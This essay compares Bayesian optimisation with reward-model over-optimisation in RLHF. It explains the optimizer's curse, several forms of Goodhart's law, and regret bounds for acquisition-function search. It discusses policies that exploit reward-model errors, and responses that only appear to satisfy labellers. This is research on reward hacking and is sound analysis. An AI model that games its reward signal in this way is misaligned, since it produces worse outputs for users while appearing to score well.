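# Does over-maximising an acquisition function predict reward-model over-optimisation?

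## What is being maximised in each case, and what does it mean to maximise too far?

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding a good design when each test takes a lot of time or money. Engineers use it to tune machine-learning systems, and chemists use it to look for useful molecules. *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2024) cites an estimate of 10⁶⁰ possible molecules, of which a laboratory can test perhaps a hundred to ten thousand. Because tests are so limited, Bayesian optimisation fits a quick-to-run statistical model, called the surrogate model, to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcomes of tests that nobody has run. The acquisition function, a score computed from the surrogate, determines which candidate to test next.

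Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or preference-based training, is one step in turning a language model that only continues text into a usable assistant. People compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This improves the responses at first, but if the training goes too far, they get worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

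Bayesian optimisation and reward-model optimisation both replace an expensive evaluation (a laboratory test or a human judgement) with a fitted model, then search for whatever scores highest on that model. Bayesian optimisation is older and has a large body of theory, so it would be useful if its failures predicted those of reward models. Whether they do depends on what each search maximises and on whether anyone checks the result before the search continues.

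### The Bayesian optimisation loop

Write f(x) for the true value of a candidate x, which only a measurement can reveal. Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, describes the procedure as a loop. With a Gaussian process as the surrogate and an optimistic score as the acquisition function, it runs like this:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the measurements so far.
2. Read off, for any candidate x, the predicted value μ(x) and the standard deviation σ(x) of that prediction.
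3. Find the x with the highest μ(x) + κσ(x).
4. Measure f at that x.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 1, until the budget runs out.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any finite set of candidates, it gives a joint normal distribution of their values. A mean function and a covariance function specify the process before any data come in. The mean function gives the expected value at each x, and the covariance function sets how strongly the values at two points move together. In Garnett's standard example, the correlation between two points falls with distance, from 1 at distance zero to about 0.6 at distance one and about 0.01 at distance three. A measurement therefore gives a lot of information about nearby points and almost none about remote ones. After noise-free measurements, μ equals the measured values at the measured points and σ is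 zero there. Far from all the data, σ returns to its prior value.

The score in step 3 is the upper confidence bound. The weight κ sets how much a candidate's uncertainty adds to its score. At κ = 0 the search picks the candidate with the highest prediction, and as κ grows it moves towards regions where the surrogate has little data. (Much of the literature writes this weight as β, which is also a common symbol for the KL penalty in preference-based training.) For a Gaussian process, κ corresponds to a probability. At κ = 2, the true value exceeds the score only about 2% of the time if the surrogate's assumptions hold. Garnett reports that most authors aim for a bound that the true value exceeds between 2% of the time and almost never, with 0.1% (a κ of about 3.1) perhaps the most common choice.

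A small example shows the score at work. Suppose two candidates remain:

- Candidate A has μ = 0.80 and σ = 0.05.
- Candidate B has μ = 0.60 and σ = 0.20.

With κ = 2, A scores 0.80 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.90 and B scores 0.60 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.00. The loop measures B, although the surrogate predicts a lower value for it. B scores higher than A whenever κ is above 4/3. Suppose B's measured value is 0.50. After refitting, μ at B is 0.50 and σ is close to zero, so B's score drops from 1.00 to 0.50. If A is far enough from B that this result doesn't change A's μ or σ, A still scores 0.90 and is measured next. Its measured value is 0.78, the budget runs out, and the chemist chooses A.

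The surrogate's prediction for B was reasonable, since the measured value of 0.50 was only half a standard deviation below it. B's score of 1.00 was twice its true value because the score is designed to be optimistic where data are scarce. It is used to choose which candidate to measure, not to predict the candidate's value. Stopping after step 3 would have been harmful because it would have meant delivering B for its high score without measuring it.

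Other acquisition functions replace the optimistic score with another, such as the expected improvement over the best result so far. Most of them look only one measurement ahead. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) defends this by arguing that the surrogate is only an approximation, so elaborate planning based on it often isn't worth the effort. That argument assumes there will be another measurement to correct errors.

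When the loop ends, the user must also choose which point to recommend, and Garnett distinguishes two extremes. The user may recommend only a point that the loop has already measured, which Garnett considers prudent where the surrogate may be wrong. Or the user may recommend the point with the highest predicted value anywhere, measured or not, and he calls the wisdom of that "a question of faith in the model's beliefs". Most of the reassurance that Bayesian optimisation offers comes from the first option, because the second allows the final recommendation to rest on an unmeasured extrapolation.

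### Preference-based training

Preference-based training starts from a language model that developers have already trained on example answers. Researchers call this model a policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer rather than score each one, because comparing two answers is much easier than grading one.

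The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a labeller preferring response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a person perceives each option's score plus some random error and picks whichever looks higher. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape.

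To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small component that produces a single number. They then adjust the network to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss for each labelled pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, call the result a "surrogate objective", which is close to the vocabulary of Bayesian optimisation.

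The two cases already differ at this stage, however. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in score matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. A chemist who expected 0.60 and measured 0.50 immediately knows the size of the error, while a developer who sees a reward of 3 has to collect more comparisons to learn anything. The standard reward model also produces only one number per response, without a σ.

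With the reward model in hand, developers have two common ways to search it.

Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt from an unchanged language model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the KL divergence to measure how far this moves the distribution of outputs. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms, which is about 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000, and 10 for N = 60,000. Each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-N stays fairly close to the starting policy unless it uses an enormous amount of compute.

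Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), generates responses, scores them with the reward model, and nudges the policy towards the responses that scored well, many thousands of times over. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))],

where the symbols have these meanings:

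- x is a prompt from the collection used in training, and y is a response that the policy π generates for it.
- E is the average over those prompts and, in the first term, over the responses as well.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score, which stays fixed throughout the search.
- π₀ is the starting policy, which serves as the reference.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the KL divergence for one prompt: the sum over all responses y of π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate.
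- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the starting policy.

Zeng and colleagues show that the best policy gives each response a probability exactly proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with the starting policy giving the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%. If the second scores two points higher, its probability rises to 45% at β = 1, 86% at β = 0.5, and more than 99% at β = 0.25.

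In that calculation, the policy shifts towards the second response by the same amount even if the reward model has misjudged it and the two-point lead is not real. Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as a guard against a policy that drifts away and exploits weaknesses of the reward model, and it does limit the drift. But it is not a counterpart of σ(x), because it penalises distance from π₀, and the reward model can score a distant response correctly or a nearby one badly.

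### Two ways to maximise too far

"Over-maximising" can mean two different things, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether Bayesian optimisation suffers from it comes from confusing them.

One meaning of maximising further is searching harder within a single round of the loop. Step 3 asks for the highest point of the acquisition function, and in a large space of candidates no optimiser is sure to find it. A user can get closer by using more starting points or more computing. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato treat too weak a search as a common fault. An earlier implementation of Bayesian optimisation for molecules had considered only about six proposals for every molecule it chose. They raised this to about a thousand, fixed two other suspected faults, and got the best overall score on a benchmark of 23 molecule-design tasks. Because they made all the changes together, it is unclear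 how much of the gain came from the harder search. Garnett suggests that a sloppy search may sometimes help, since it spreads the measurements around a little and so offsets the short-sightedness of the usual acquisition functions. In either case, a measurement follows every search. If a perfect optimiser finds a candidate that scores highly only because of a flaw in the surrogate, one test is wasted, and the refitted surrogate includes the result.

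Maximising too far can also mean continuing the search too long without any new measurement. The fitted model stays fixed while the search pushes its score higher. Gao and colleagues use this meaning when they define over-optimisation as optimising against "static learned models" until the true objective suffers. In their experiments, a larger reward model stands in for the human labellers, and the scores it gives the responses first rise and then fall as the search continues.

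Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that over-optimises does get better at its task of scoring well on the reward model, but that was the wrong task to give it. This distinction seems right for the policy but is less clear-cut for the reward model, which may have generalised badly from the pairs it was trained on to the unusual responses that the search finds. A surrogate can fail in the same way far from its data, and the comparison between the two fields is most useful here.

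Offline optimisation is a close relative of Bayesian optimisation in which researchers have a fixed set of designs with known values, such as proteins from past experiments, and cannot test any more (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*). The simplest method fits a neural network to those values, then alters a design step by step in whatever direction raises the network's prediction, and returns the design it reaches after a set number of steps. Kim and colleagues call offline optimisation a "zero-round" version of the interactive search. They note that an interactive search seeks out uncertain regions because a measurement there is informative, whereas offline methods often avoid them.

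| | Bayesian optimisation | Preference-based training | Offline optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted object | Surrogate with a prediction and a standard deviation | Reward model with one score per response | Surrogate, in the simplest case with a prediction only |
| Searcher | Numerical optimiser, run afresh each round | Best-of-N or reinforcement learning | Gradient ascent on the design |
| Score | μ(x) + κσ(x), or another acquisition function | r(x, y), often with a KL penalty | Predicted value |
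| When labels arrive | After every choice | Before the search, in the basic recipe | Before the search, and never again |
| What comes out | Usually the best measured point | A policy whose outputs nobody has measured in full | A design that nobody has measured |

In the last two rows, preference-based training matches offline optimisation rather than the closed loop. Experiments that vary the effort spent on step 3 inside a working loop are evidence about whether harder solving hurts while measurements continue. Evidence about what happens once measurements stop comes from experiments on offline optimisation and on reward models. Finding that a better acquisition optimiser does no harm therefore does not show that a reward model is safe to optimise hard.

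The columns overlap somewhat. Gao and colleagues think it better to collect fresh human labels from time to time and retrain the reward model on them, which creates a loop, though with a great many policy updates between measurements. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also uses an acquisition function to decide which pairs to send to the labellers. In 38 runs on a two-dimensional test function, a mixture of exploring uncertain pairs and exploiting promising ones reached the optimum with the fewest comparisons. Bayesian optimisation would predict this, but the result may not carry over to a language model, which is far more complex than a smooth function of two variables.

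Even with a fully closed loop, the two cases would still differ in what is measured. In the textbook case, Bayesian optimisation observes f(x) itself, with some noise, whereas a preference label records someone's judgement of two texts. That judgement can differ from what people actually want. Labellers may, for instance, pick the answer that only appears to do what they wanted. Gao and colleagues count this gap as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their own experiments leave out. Collecting more labels of that kind would make the reward model match the labellers' judgements more closely, but not what people actually want.

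## Why does a search find the errors of the model it searches?

Every fitted model scores some candidates too high and others too low. A point of overestimation raises a candidate's score as much as a point of real value, so a search for the highest score tends to keep candidates that the model overrates. It discards underrated candidates before anyone can discover their real value. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even if the model's errors average zero over all the candidates.

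*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the context of decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints the paper's simplest example, in which three projects are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average zero if the analyst repeated the study many times, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This average rises to 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten.

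The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the project that is truly best. That second estimate is unbiased, so on average it equals the best project's true value, which is at least as high as the winner's true value. On average, then, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the winner's true value. This result requires only that the estimates are unbiased, so the errors can have any distribution with that property and can depend on each other.

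The size of the curse does depend on such details. It shrinks when the candidates differ more in true value, because the best one then usually has the highest estimate. If the three projects are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the analyst picks the right project 73% of the time. (The 2006 paper printed 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) The curse also shrinks when the candidates share their errors. If one mistaken assumption raises every estimate by the same amount, it gives no candidate an advantage. A thousand near-identical responses from a language model probably share much of their error, so they give a search fewer chances to go wrong than a thousand unrelated ones would.

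### How fast the error grows with the search

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call the over-prediction at the winner a "selection tax". They assume that the errors average zero and are σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that their tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a search over N candidates, the expected selection tax is then at most 2σ√(ln N), however the errors depend on one another. Their proof also gives a tighter limit, σ√(2 ln(N + 1)).

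For the lower bound they use the case in which all candidates have the same true value and the errors are independent and normal. There the expected over-prediction is at least (1 − 1/e) · σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), where Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the level that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. This also grows like √(ln N), so no better general bound could grow more slowly. With σ = 1 the figures are:

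| Candidates searched | Lower bound | Actual average, equal true values and independent normal errors | Tighter upper bound | 2√(ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.54 | 2.19 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 5.26 |
| 100,000 | 2.70 | 4.38 | 4.80 | 6.79 |

The average error at the winner grows slowly with the number of candidates searched. Increasing that number from 10 to 100,000 does not quite triple the error.

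"Unbiased" in the decision-analysis example refers to repeating the study, but developers train a reward model once, and from then on its error on any given response is fixed. *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, an essay built around a simulation, ends by asking what an unbiased proxy could mean in that situation. One workable answer is that the randomness comes from the candidates. In best-of-N, the errors on the N responses are a random sample of all the errors the reward model makes, so the curse still applies to the winner. But repeating the search doesn't average these errors away, because the reward model overrates the same response by the same amount each time.

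### Disappointment without decline

The optimizer's curse explains why the candidate a search selects has a lower true value than its score, but not why searching harder selects a worse candidate, which is what happens in over-optimisation.

The simplest model shows the gap between the two. Let X be the true value of a randomly drawn candidate and Z the model's error on it, both normal with mean zero and independent of each other. The search sees only the proxy score U = X + Z. The expected true value at a given score is

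E[X | U = u] = u · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If value and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and a candidate's value is on average half its score. When both variances are 1, the best of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.18 and an average value of 1.09. The averages rise to 4.58 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000, and to 6.20 and 3.10 for the best of 100,000. The gap between score and value nearly triples from the smallest search to the largest, but the average value of the best-scoring candidate keeps rising too.

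Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to normal errors that are correlated with the true value. If their covariance is c, the slope becomes (Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c). They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption the slope can be negative, in which case raising the proxy lowers the expected true value from the start. Either way the relation is a straight line, so if a measured curve rises and then falls, value and error cannot be jointly normal.

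Researchers usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a very weak version of it in the normal case. As the selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and true value among the top-scoring candidates goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and their average true value keeps rising. A falling correlation at the top therefore does not by itself show that the search has started to do harm.

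### What makes the true value fall

One cause of a real decline is that the model is much less accurate on some candidates than on others. Suppose that 99% of candidates have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the model scores them exactly. The other 1% all have a true value of −2, and the model scores them with normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The correlation between score and true value over the whole population is 0.96, which most people would consider good.

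A randomly drawn candidate scores below u with probability F(u) = 0.99 Φ(u) + 0.01 Φ((u + 2)/3), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ is its density. The expected true value of the best of N is then

N ∫ F(u)ᴺ⁻¹ · [0.99 · u · φ(u) − 2 · 0.01 · φ((u + 2)/3)/3] du,

where the first term in the bracket covers winners from the accurate group and the second covers winners from the flawed one. Working this out gives:

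| Candidates searched | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Chance that the winner is one of the flawed 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 5.6 | −1.5 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 7.7 | −2.0 | almost 100% |

The true value of the selected candidate peaks at a pool size of around 200 and then collapses, while its score keeps rising. In a pool of 100,000, about 1,000 candidates are flawed, and the highest score among them is −2 + 3 × 3.24 = 7.7. The highest score among the 99,000 good ones is about 4.4. Because the search selects the highest score, a wide spread of errors matters little in a small sample but determines the result in a large one.

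*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* finds the same pattern in a different set-up. A trader asks a computer to forecast her profit at randomly chosen selling dates, and the forecasts are unbiased but noisier for later dates. With noiseless forecasts, more samples always brought her closer to the best date. With the uneven noise, more samples lowered her average profit, and eventually she did worse than picking a date at random.

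A fitted model is usually more accurate on some inputs than on others. A Gaussian process estimates this variation through σ. A reward model is presumably also less accurate on responses unlike its training pairs, but it provides no comparable estimate of its error.

Another cause is a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values are far more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study candidates whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors independent of those values. When the error is exponential, the true value of the selected candidates rises and then levels off. When it follows a power law, the true value rises, falls sharply, and ends at 0.5, the average from picking at random. Under a power law, the likeliest explanation for an enormous score is one enormous error, which is as likely for a bad candidate as for a good one. Huge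 normal errors are so rare that a very high score more likely comes from a good candidate with a moderately large error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for searches that accept anything scoring above a threshold, again with independent errors. As the threshold rises, the expected true value returns to the average of the unselected population if the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

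In both results, the search does at least as well on average as a random draw, because being better can only improve a candidate's chance of winning when the error is independent of the true value. The search can do worse only if the errors depend on the true value, as they do in the 99%/1% example, where only the bad candidates have errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an extreme case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a fatter tail for worse candidates. As the selection gets stricter, the expected true value falls without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder case, in which the largest errors go with low true values, and the selected value falls to the lowest possible, well below the population average. So if a measured curve shows quality falling below its starting level under optimisation, independent error of any kind is not enough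 to explain it.

It is uncertain whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. They think this suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and that error and true value are probably not independent in practice. Uneven error is therefore a more likely explanation than heavy tails, at least for reward models like Starling.

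The model can also fail without any randomness. Suppose that the true value of a design is f(x) = x − x²/4 and that all the data lie between x = 0 and x = 1. The best straight line through them is about 0.04 + 0.75x, and its error within that range is at most about 0.04. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.54, but the true value is 1.00, the maximum of f. At x = 4 the prediction is 3.04 and the true value is 0, and at x = 6 they are 4.54 and −3. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this extremal Goodhart, as opposed to the regressional Goodhart of the optimizer's curse, and compare the difference to that between extrapolation and interpolation. The danger here depends on how far the search moves from the data, not on how many candidates it examines. A search could safely score a million designs between 0 and 1, but a few steps of gradient ascent past x = 2 would lower the true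 value. For a reward model, this suggests that reinforcement learning, which changes what the policy produces, is more dangerous than a best-of-N search of modest size.

Average accuracy does not show where the decline will begin in any of these cases. Reducing the error spread in the flawed 1% from 3 to 2 raises the overall correlation only from 0.96 to 0.98, but moves the peak from about 200 candidates to about 3,000. Ma and Zhao prove that a model can have an R² (the share of variation it explains) arbitrarily close to 1 and still give its highest score to the worst candidate. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that a harmful decline is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. Their first claim is right if overall accuracy is the only information available. The second depends on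 how errors are distributed in actual systems, which the theorems do not establish.

### Does a Bayesian estimate remove the problem?

The standard reply is to adjust the scores before choosing a candidate. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the true values, and adds a distribution for the errors. From these and the observed scores, she computes each candidate's posterior mean, its expected true value given what she has observed. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean, and call the adjustment "disciplined skepticism". If the prior and the error distribution are both right, the disappointment disappears on average, because the posterior mean is already the average true value of candidates with such scores, and knowing which one won adds no information beyond the scores themselves.

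In the simple normal model, the posterior mean is the regression formula above. It multiplies every score by the same fraction, which makes the analyst's forecast more accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same candidate wins.

When errors are uneven, accounting for them changes which candidate to choose. An analyst who knows the make-up of the 99%/1% population, but not which group a candidate belongs to, would expect a true value of 1.96 from a score of 2. The expected value peaks at about 2.65 for a score of 3.05, then drops to 0.5 at a score of 4 and −1.9 at 5. Given 100,000 candidates, she therefore picks one that scores near 3.05 over the one that scores 7.7. She gets 2.65 on average, compared with −2 for the naive search, and searching more never lowers her average.

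If she thinks the flawed group makes up 0.1% of candidates when it is really 1%, she takes a candidate that scores about 3.75, expects 3.4 and gets 1.6, which is disappointing but still far better than −2. If she has the share right but thinks the errors in the flawed group have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 3, she believes a flawed candidate almost never gets a high score. She therefore trusts the 7.7 and ends up with −2 like everyone else. She should have inferred that her assumptions were wrong, because a score of 7.7 is almost impossible under them. But Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the hypotheses she started with, and those did not include the correct one.

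Abram Demski makes a general form of this objection in the essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, where he retracts his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart. He argues that the guarantee against disappointment assumes either that the prior is objectively correct or at least that one of its hypotheses is true, an assumption called realizability. He thinks neither is realistic, because the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses a system can hold. He also doubts that averaging over many imperfect proxies helps, since the average is another imperfect proxy. Even if the true objective is among the hypotheses, a hard enough search may sacrifice it completely for gains on the others. By his rough worst-case analysis, the search is certain to take the true objective into account only if that objective has more than half of the weight.

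The essay was partly a response to Stuart Armstrong, who had argued that properly accounting for uncertainty defeats Goodhart's law. In the discussion below it, Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary and says he would ensure it by constructing a set of objectives large enough to contain the right one. He disputes the one-half figure, which he says holds only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. He argues that if people lose a lot whenever any one important thing runs short, a compromise between objectives will tend to protect every important thing. Demski accepts that more assumptions of this kind are needed but isn't sure he wants to make them about resources. They agree that the added information reduces the problem, but neither shows that it eliminates the problem.

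Demski's objection doesn't refute the theorem, which always had a condition attached. It also doesn't rule out a partial benefit, which he perhaps understates. The analyst who was wrong by a factor of ten about the flawed group still avoided most of the damage. After the simulated trader switched to Bayesian updates, her average profit rose steadily with more forecasts, although none of her hypotheses exactly matched the computer's real behaviour. So a prior can be somewhat wrong and still be useful, as long as it doesn't rule out large errors where the search will end up.

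Ben-Haim asks of the probability distributions for values and errors, "where do you get these pdf's?" Hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates the prior from the whole collection of candidates, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper a year later both used it. But scores alone reveal only the sum Var(X) + Var(Z). Splitting it into value and error requires knowing how large the errors are, which usually means measuring some true values. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, avoid a prior by estimating the optimistic bias from the data and subtracting it. In a portfolio problem with 40 dimensions and 100 observations, their correction identified the best setting of the method, whereas the uncorrected average had made the portfolios look too good. The correction works for sampling noise,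 when the data come from the same distribution that will later determine the outcome, but it does not help at x = 6 when all the data lie between 0 and 1.

Demski trusts calibration more than Bayesian updating. Estimates are calibrated, in his sense, if nobody can improve them by systematically lowering the high ones or raising the low ones. An analyst who has often seen a score of 5 turn out to be worth −2 will stop believing scores of 5, whatever her prior was. He concedes that this works only for scores she has seen often enough, and that rare extremes remain a danger. A closed loop measures those extremes, whereas developers who train a reward model once, on comparisons of ordinary responses, have almost no extreme cases to calibrate on.

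## Does maximising the acquisition function more fully harm Bayesian optimisation?

In a closed loop, a measurement corrects the surrogate after every search, so searching harder for the maximum of the acquisition function should do little damage. It helps under the standard assumptions, and more often than not in experiments. The exceptions mostly involve a κ that is too small for the data, or a search space full of candidates unlike any in the training data.

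### Why a full search helps in theory

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analysed the loop with the optimistic score, which they call GP-UCB. Their proof relies on a confidence band: at every candidate x, the true value f(x) lies within κσ(x) of the prediction μ(x). Let x⋆ be the best candidate and xₜ the one that the search selects in round t. Suppose that the search is imperfect, so that some other candidate may score up to ε more than xₜ. Then:

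1. f(x⋆) ≤ μ(x⋆) + κσ(x⋆), because the band holds at x⋆.
2. μ(x⋆) + κσ(x⋆) ≤ μ(xₜ) + κσ(xₜ) + ε, because no candidate outscores xₜ by more than ε.
3. μ(xₜ) ≤ f(xₜ) + κσ(xₜ), because the band holds at xₜ.

Combining the three lines gives

f(x⋆) − f(xₜ) ≤ 2κσ(xₜ) + ε.

The left-hand side is the regret, the value lost by measuring xₜ instead of the best candidate. Srinivas and colleagues prove the case ε = 0, and the extra term passes straight through the same argument. (A pessimistic score has a matching bound, which depends on σ at the best candidate instead of the chosen one.)

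In the earlier example with κ = 2, the full search chose candidate B, whose σ was 0.20, so the bound on the regret was 0.80. The actual regret was 0.28, because A was worth 0.78 and B was worth 0.50. A sloppy search that stopped at A would have had ε = 0.10 and a bound of 0.30, since A's σ was 0.05. A full search therefore doesn't always have the better guarantee within a single round. Its advantage builds up over many rounds, because regret from a high σ brings information that regret from ε does not.

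Srinivas and colleagues make this precise. If the measurement noise has standard deviation s, measuring xₜ provides ½ log(1 + σ(xₜ)²/s²) units of information about f. If the search kept selecting points with a large σ, the total information would grow in proportion to the number of measurements T. For a smooth function it cannot grow that fast, because each measurement also reveals a lot about the neighbouring points. With the covariance function in Garnett's example, the squared exponential, the most that T measurements can reveal grows no faster than (log T)ᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of dimensions. So σ at the selected points has to shrink, and the average regret per round is at most

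√(C · κ² · γ / T) + the average of ε,

where γ is the most information that T measurements can provide, κ is the weight in the last round, and C depends only on the noise. The square root goes to zero as T grows. The best of the T measured points is at least as good as their average, so it approaches the optimum too, provided that the search errors also die away. Without noise, convergence can be much faster. De Freitas, Smola and Zoghi (2012), in *Exponential Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Bandits with Deterministic Observations*, prove that the regret of a related algorithm falls almost exponentially with the number of measurements.

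If every round misses the maximum by 0.1, this bound on the average regret never drops below 0.1. But if the misses shrink so that the accumulated inaccuracy grows slowly enough, the average regret still goes to zero, as Kim, Liu and Chen (2025) prove in *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition*. They also show that picking the highest-scoring of a set of random candidates is enough if the set grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Earlier theory for a related algorithm required a set that grew like t²ᵈ, where t is the round and d is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, that means about 10¹² candidates by round 100, instead of a number on the order of 100. These are long-run results, however, and a chemist with 30 measurements may care more about how fast the regret falls than about whether it eventually reaches zero.

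### What the theory assumes

The guarantee requires the following:

- The objective is a random draw from the same Gaussian process that the surrogate uses, with normal noise of known variance.
- κ is large enough for the confidence band to hold at all candidates and in all rounds at once. For n candidates and a failure probability of δ, κ = √(2 log(n t² π² / 6δ)) is enough in round t.
- If the candidates form a continuous region, that region is bounded and the objective is fairly smooth. The squared-exponential covariance satisfies this condition, but some processes with very jagged paths do not.
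- The user measures xₜ and refits the surrogate before choosing again.

With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a κ of 4.4 in the first round and 6.9 in the thousandth. Most authors use a value between 2 and 3.1 (see the first section). At κ = 2, the best candidate may be among the roughly 2% whose true values exceed their scores.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a fixed objective that isn't a random draw. The objective must be smooth, as defined by the covariance function, and the user needs an upper limit on its roughness. This setting is more realistic, but by round 100 the formula for κ gives a value in the hundreds. At that value, the search would spread its measurements out, and the predictions would have little effect on where it measured.

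Users have good reasons to choose a smaller κ. In their own simulations, with 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.1, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing κ by √5, which lowers it to between 2.0 and 3.1. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, warns that the theoretical values can cause too much exploration. In *Exploring Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Cheng and colleagues (2025) plot the 25 points chosen at each κ on a function of two variables, and the points become steadily more dispersed as κ rises from 1 to about 3 and then to 10. A smaller κ saves measurements when the surrogate is good, but the theorem no longer applies, and maximising the acquisition function fully can then do harm.

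### The case for a strong search

Wilson, Hutter and Deisenroth (2018), in *Maximizing acquisition functions for Bayesian optimization*, use decision theory to argue for full maximisation. Most acquisition functions are the expected usefulness of a measurement under the surrogate's predictions. Expected improvement, for example, averages the amount by which the outcome would beat the best result so far, counting any other outcome as zero. Bayes' decision rule is to choose the measurement with the highest expected usefulness, so a search that misses the maximum departs from the rule. Wilson and colleagues write that weak searches consistently lower performance, and that their improved search techniques brought reliable and often substantial gains. The search is hardest when the user measures several candidates at once. Choosing four designs with ten settings each, for instance, means searching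 40 dimensions.

Their argument depends on the quality of the surrogate's predictions and of the chosen measure of usefulness, and for the optimistic score that measure is rather strange. Wilson and colleagues show that μ + κσ equals the average of μ + κ√(π/2) · |y − μ| over the predicted outcomes y, so an outcome far below the prediction counts as much as one equally far above it. This makes sense as a way to seek information, but nobody wants a bad result in itself. Maximising this score exactly is therefore harder to justify as the rational choice than maximising expected improvement exactly.

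A local search climbs the acquisition function from one starting point and may stop at a lower peak. *On Local Optimizers of Acquisition Functions in Bayesian Optimization* (Kim and Choi, 2019) studies how much this matters. If a single climb reaches the highest peak with probability p, N climbs from different starting points all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.3, the probability of missing it is 70% with one climb, 17% with five and 0.08% with twenty.

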